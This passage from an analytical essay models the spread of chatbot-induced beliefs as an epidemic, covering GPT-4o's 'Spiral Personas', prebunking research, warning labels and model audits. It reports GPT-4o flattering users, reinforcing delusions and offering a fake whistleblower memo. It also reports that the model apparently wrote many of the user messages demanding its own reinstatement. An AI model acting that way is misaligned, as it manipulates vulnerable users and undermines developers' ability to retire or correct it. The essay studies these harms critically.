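The link between harm and spread is the condition with the least evidence. Nobody has recorded both how many copies people made of each seed in a set and what happened to its users. Brinsa's remark about low engagement suggests that public evangelism recruited few people. If mild and harmful personas both recruit almost nobody that way, there is little difference in spread for selection to act on.

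### Where the comparison with parasites breaks down

Douglas lists several differences between personas and parasites. Users and models can combine pieces of different seeds, so a strain may not stay intact for long. Companies replace the models every few months, whereas a parasite and its host usually evolve together over long periods. People also control the training and the platforms. Douglas guesses that recombination will matter less than it might, because a strong sense of identity seems to help a persona spread. On the evidence so far, replacing models looks like the more serious problem, since it can end many lineages on one day for reasons unrelated to how well they were spreading.

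Unlike parasites, language models can also plan. The posting schedule that Lopez decoded reads like a marketing plan, and a model could have devised it without generations of trial and error. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argued that these patterns do not evolve by Darwinian selection and proposed "economic parasitism" as an alternative, in which a capable model may exploit people when that serves its goals and stop when it no longer does. Whether a persona's intentions matter depends on which account is right. If selection is at work, a sincerely kind persona could still be harmful. If the model is choosing its tactics, its goals are the best guide to what it will do next.

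Douglas replied that there is a middle ground between blind selection and careful planning. People developed safe ways of preparing food by keeping whatever worked, without knowing why it did. A persona could likewise plan some of its spread, while most of it came from selection among many semi-random variations. Selection also has an advantage when people are looking for bad intentions, because it can favour personas that have none but happen to spread well. This is a reasonable defence of the possibility, but it makes the theory harder to test, since planning and selection can both produce a persona that spreads efficiently.

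### Selection by developers

Selection may instead have happened during training. The commenter who thought that training had rewarded GPT-4o for vaguely spiritual talk described three things such a model might learn to do. It could produce such talk when a conversation is already heading that way, steer a receptive user towards it, or gradually make users more receptive. The commenter considered the first easy to learn, the second moderately easy, and the third out of reach for a model like GPT-4o, because training would have to connect a reply with the user's behaviour months later.

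This account does not depend on seeds. According to CivAI, the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously, and Lopez found that GPT-4o would take up the themes of Spiralism with little encouragement. TechRepublic describes Anthropic research in which emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved open-weight models away from their usual assistant character far more than coding and writing tasks did. Long personal conversations could therefore produce similar personas in many places without any copying.

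Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o's training favoured pleasing answers. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* quotes OpenAI admitting that the model had skewed towards "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses. It also mentions a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI designed features to foster dependency. None of this shows that OpenAI wanted spirals, since a reward for agreement could have produced them as a by-product.

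Developers' choices also involve a trade-off between harm and spread, but a different one. Suppose that a change in training makes 999 users in 1,000 spend 1% more time with a chatbot, and causes a breakdown in the remaining user, who never returns. Total use rises by about 0.9%. A developer who looked only at usage would keep the change, because the people it harms are too few to offset the gain. In Anderson and May's model, harm slows a pathogen's spread by removing the hosts that carry it, whereas here losing the harmed user barely reduces total use.

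The developer suffers instead when other people notice the harm and respond with complaints, lawsuits and news reports. *Death is overrated* suggests that detection may shape the evolution of diseases in a similar way, for example if people isolate or cull hosts with visible symptoms. Because this penalty depends on people seeing the harm, a chatbot that made millions of people slightly worse at judging evidence would probably escape it.

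Users also influence which models survive. OpenAI (2026) explains that it restored GPT-4o after first withdrawing it because some paying users said they needed more time and preferred the model. CivAI quotes an OpenAI employee who found that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return. This is the part of the episode that most resembles a parasite making its host protect it, and it kept the model available for about six more months.

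The evidence so far favours selection by developers as the main cause of the 2025 wave, because cases rose and fell with changes to one company's model. Selection among seeds may have played a smaller part. Researchers could test this by collecting dated seeds from Reddit and running them all on a single fixed model. If seeds from late 2025 produced a persona no more often than those from April, copying had not made the seeds more effective. If they produced one more often, researchers could check whether the resulting conversations had also become more harmful.

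## Resistance, correction and changes to the model

A public health agency that wants fewer people to blame their routers could teach people to resist the claim, talk believers out of it, or ask the developer to correct the chatbot's answer. The best choice depends on how the belief spreads.

### Protecting people or changing the source

If a share p of people are immune and people mix at random, each believer convinces R0(1 − p) others at the start of an outbreak instead of R0. The outbreak cannot grow once

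p > 1 − 1/R0

Epidemiologists call this the herd immunity threshold, because above it even people who are not immune are fairly safe. With the R0 of 3 from the router example, the threshold is 67%, and *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* gives the same figure for a disease with that R0.

Imperfect protection requires more coverage. *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* divides the herd immunity threshold by the vaccine's efficacy, E. For a belief, E would be the share of adoptions that the protection prevents. If R0 is 3 and E is 80%, 83% of people need protection. If E is 50%, the required coverage is 133%, so protecting everyone would not be enough. Protection can stop an outbreak only if R0 is below 1/(1 − E).

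When everyone gets the belief from a chatbot, there is no such threshold. Protecting one user does not protect the others, but a corrected answer reaches everyone who asks. The table shows the long-run share of believers under each option in the earlier model that combines a chatbot with person-to-person spread, again with a = 0.001 and γ = 0.01 per day.

| R0 | No response | 60% of people fully immune | Believers drop the belief twice as fast | Chatbot makes the claim a tenth as often |
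|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 54% | 8.5% | 20% | 50% |

Correcting the chatbot works best in the first two rows and hardly at all in the third, where believers keep convincing one another. Talking people out of a belief, as chatbots have done with conspiracy theories, helps in every row. Most online posts spread only a short way from person to person, so beliefs from chatbots probably belong in the first two rows more often than in the third. The table also overstates the benefit of protection, since nobody has made 60% of a population fully immune to a belief.

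### Psychological inoculation

The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people could build up resistance to persuasion much as they do to disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains that a weakened argument prompts a person to prepare a defence, just as a weakened pathogen prompts the body to make antibodies. A psychological inoculation warns people that somebody may try to mislead them, then shows them a mild example and what is wrong with it. Doing this before people meet the false claim is also called prebunking.

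Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden applied the idea to manipulation techniques instead of particular claims. In their online game Bad News, players learn six techniques, including impersonation and conspiracy theories, as they spread misinformation to try to gain followers. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) used five short videos for the same purpose in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. In a field experiment, about 5.4 million YouTube users were shown 90-second inoculation videos as advertisements.

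*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how long inoculation protects people against misinformation, in five experiments with 11,759 people. In the first, participants read a misleading petition that suggested scientists disagree about climate change. The petition lowered their estimates of scientific agreement by 4.8 percentage points. Among people who had first read an inoculating text, estimates rose by 7.3 points. The table gives the effects of three formats in standard deviations.

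| Format | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24, possibly chance | Not detected |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not given | 0.23 |

The video figures come from the last experiment. According to the article's discussion, however, the videos' effect faded within two weeks. A second video that repeated the lesson raised the effect at 29 days to 0.44, but one that repeated only the warning left it at 0.26. The effect therefore seems to fade more because people forget the lesson than because they lose motivation.

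Maertens and colleagues stress that inoculation protects less than a vaccine does and wears off faster. One advantage is that a lesson about a technique can help people resist claims the lesson didn't mention. Inoculation is hard to put into an epidemic model because vaccine trials count infections, while these experiments measured how reliable or manipulative people thought a post was. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations therefore can't be read as an efficacy of 30%, and calculating E from it requires knowing how many people would otherwise have adopted the belief.

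The evidence also comes mainly from headlines, posts and videos. *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out that a chatbot may mix manipulative replies with helpful ones, and that it is unclear whether prebunking works in such conversations.

### Doubt about true claims

People who rate false headlines as less reliable after an inoculation may have become better at spotting falsehoods, or they may have become more suspicious of all headlines. For example, if their average rating falls from 3 to 2 for false headlines and from 5 to 4 for true ones, they have become no better at telling the two apart.

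Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, argue that the Bad News game mostly makes players more sceptical of all news, rather than better at telling true from false. An earlier reanalysis by two of them found better discrimination between true and false news in only two studies, and they suspected that the choice of headlines explained both results. In one of those studies, all 1,002 participants, who were in India, saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. The game did not detectably improve discrimination or increase general scepticism.

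*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) replied to the earlier reanalysis by pooling 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Games and videos both helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more sceptical overall. One of the researchers, van der Linden, helped create the game, but a small real benefit could explain both sides' results. Apart from the Indian study, the significant improvements that Seabrooke and colleagues list are between 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations, which an experiment with 150 people would usually miss.

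Inoculation may change what people share even when it leaves their judgement intact. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* found that, in a simulated social network, inoculated people's odds of sharing legitimate posts were 32% to 61% lower than other people's. Tagging particular posts as false did not reduce the sharing of legitimate ones. The analysis was exploratory, but if the same happens outside the experiment, inoculation lowers R for true beliefs too.

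In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem. They taught people 13 groups of persuasion strategies, drawn from 214,646 fact-checked claims, and reminded them that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false. Among 749 Americans who rated true claims and false ones written by AI, average belief in the true claims was almost the same with and without the training. With the training, the gap between ratings of true and false claims was wider by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which could be chance. For claims on unfamiliar topics, where chatbot users most need help, the gap was wider by 0.42 points.

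The reminder had a larger effect on one of the language models that took the same test. When Gemini 2.5 Flash learned the strategies without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its ratings of false claims did not fall.

### Labels and warnings

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to change its effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and neither support nor willingness to share the message differed significantly between the groups.

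The same is true in conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that a persuasive chatbot moved 1,500 British participants by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so few of them could have learned this from the label. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. This rule is unlikely to lower adoption rates much, though it may be worth having for other reasons.

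When the researchers also showed participants the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the shift fell to 6.3 points. A more general warning may also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that language models make mistakes, can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced attitude change by an estimated 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference, and general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

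The 48% is an average of the percentage reductions for each topic. If the reductions are averaged in points instead, the warning removed about 2.1 points of an 8.4-point shift, or a quarter, so the size of the benefit depends on how the topics are weighted. The chatbot may not have caused all of the 8.4-point shift, because it usually argued against people's starting position and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway.

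These warnings protect a user from the chatbot but not from a friend who repeats what the chatbot said. They lower a but do not change β, so warning everybody would not produce herd immunity, as a vaccine can. If a warning halved a in the table above, the share of believers would fall from 9% to 4.8% with an R0 of 0, but only from 54% to 52% with an R0 of 2.

Disclosing a chatbot's instructions also helps only if the instructions are the problem, and the chatbot that blamed the router had not been told to do so. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentions honest mistakes, but they tested it only with chatbots instructed to persuade, and they showed it to users immediately before the conversation. Users who saw the same notice every day might stop reading it.

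### A model of prebunking

Rai, Sharma and Meena (2025), in *IPSR Model*, built prebunking into a rumour model. Its four groups are ignorant people, prebunked people, spreaders and stiflers, who know the claim but do not spread it. Ignorant people become prebunked at one constant rate, and prebunked people forget and become ignorant again at another. If x, p and y are the shares of ignorant people, prebunked people and spreaders, the equation for spreaders can be written as

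dy/dt = βxy + (1 − E)βpy − γy

where E is the reduction in a prebunked person's chance of becoming a spreader. At the start nearly everyone is either ignorant or prebunked, so each spreader produces R0(1 − Ep) others, which leads to the same threshold as for an imperfect vaccine.

In the main simulation, β is 0.1 and γ is 0.04, so R0 is 2.5. Prebunking has an efficacy of 90% and has reached 37% of people, which lowers the reproduction number to 1.67. The claim still spreads, and stopping it would take 67% coverage. In another simulation the efficacy is 50%, and the number stays at 1.25 even if everybody is prebunked. Rai and colleagues conclude that wide coverage limits the spread, which is right, but at that efficacy it could not prevent an outbreak. (They also give a second formula for R0, which produces 1.36 instead of 1.67. The two agree on whether a claim spreads but not on how fast.)

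High coverage is hard to maintain because people forget the prebunking. With the rates in the main simulation, the prebunked share would settle at one third before any misinformation appeared. If the unit of time is a day, people forget after 50 days on average. Keeping two thirds of the population prebunked would then mean reaching about 1.3% of it every day, or 13,000 people in a city of a million.

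Rai and colleagues assume that prebunking works, so their model does not show that it does. They chose the parameters by hand and had no data to fit. Their values imply that only one in 60 meetings between a spreader and an ignorant person creates a new spreader. The other 59 create stiflers, who never change their minds however often they hear the claim. If its assumptions hold, the model can show how coverage, efficacy and forgetting combine. It has no shared source, so it cannot show what prebunking would achieve while a chatbot kept repeating the claim.

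### GPT-4o and its successor

A developer can change a chatbot for all its users within days. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o shortly after releasing it, because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The withdrawal did not end the wave of Spiral Personas, which had begun weeks earlier under a previous version.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5. Another language model played a user who raised conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience, starting from 14 openings. Each conversation lasted 20 turns, and two research assistants graded every reply. The researchers ran 56 conversations in all, using both the ordinary ChatGPT interface and the API, which programmers use to connect their software to the model.

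In the ordinary interface, GPT-4o scored three times as high per turn as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo and then a fake official denial. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end, when the simulated user was in deeper trouble. GPT-5 still flattered the user about once per turn, more often than it disagreed.

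The threefold difference is a rough estimate because there were 14 conversations per condition and the graders agreed only moderately. Simulated users also have no beliefs to change, so a two-thirds drop in harmful replies could come with a much larger or smaller drop in adoptions.

The audit also shows that estimates depend on how and when a model is tested. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the ordinary interface. An earlier benchmark tested GPT-5 through the API in August 2025 and found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues tested nominally the same model in October, helpful behaviour was far more common. A transmission rate measured in August could have been out of date by October, and a researcher who saw cases fall might have credited a warning campaign when the model had changed.

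### What happened to the users

Users protested when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, and again when it retired the model there in February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes people who had treated GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and found its successors cold and robotic. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protests and found practical losses as well. Some users had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, then lost it without notice.

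Some Spiral Personas moved to other companies' chatbots, but nobody seems to have counted how many moved or how long they lasted. The removal of GPT-4o was also incomplete, since the model remained available through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The sharp fall in posts after February resembles the fall in cases after a contaminated well is closed. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still using GPT-4o each day by then (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so if the model's retirement caused the fall, that small group must have written a large share of the posts. This is plausible, because the people most attached to their personas had the strongest reason to keep using the old model. In that case, the fall in posts may be a poor measure of how many other users were still adopting such beliefs in private.

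### When the belief is true

The formulas for stopping a belief from spreading are the same whether the belief is true or false. For example, Feynman diagrams spread among American physicists with an R0 of about 7, so making 86% of those physicists immune would have stopped the spread of a useful method.

Even a small loss of trust can outweigh the benefit of inoculation, because most of the news people see is true. Suppose someone encounters 950 true claims and 50 false ones. Training lowers their belief in the false claims from 40% to 30%, and in the true ones from 80% to 78%. They then hold five fewer false beliefs and 19 fewer true ones. The training would break even only if it lowered belief in true claims by about half a percentage point or less. Guo and colleagues designed their test to rule out losses larger than 0.3 standard deviations, which is much too coarse to detect a loss that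 small.

If people learn to distrust a style of argument, they may also reject accurate claims that use it, and minority views are at particular risk. Guo and colleagues found appeals to fear in 30% of fact-checked claims, but an accurate warning about a dangerous medicine also appeals to fear. A mistaken correction to the chatbot reaches everyone who asks about the subject, and filtering its training data could remove a true claim that few reliable sources have covered.

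Developers could check for overcorrection by adding conversations in which the user's odd belief is right. Kirgis and colleagues' audit had none, since all 14 openings involved conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. The woman who sleeps badly might tell the chatbot that her router keeps her awake because its light blinks all night. A chatbot that has learned to dismiss every complaint about routers could do well in an audit like theirs and still give her bad advice.
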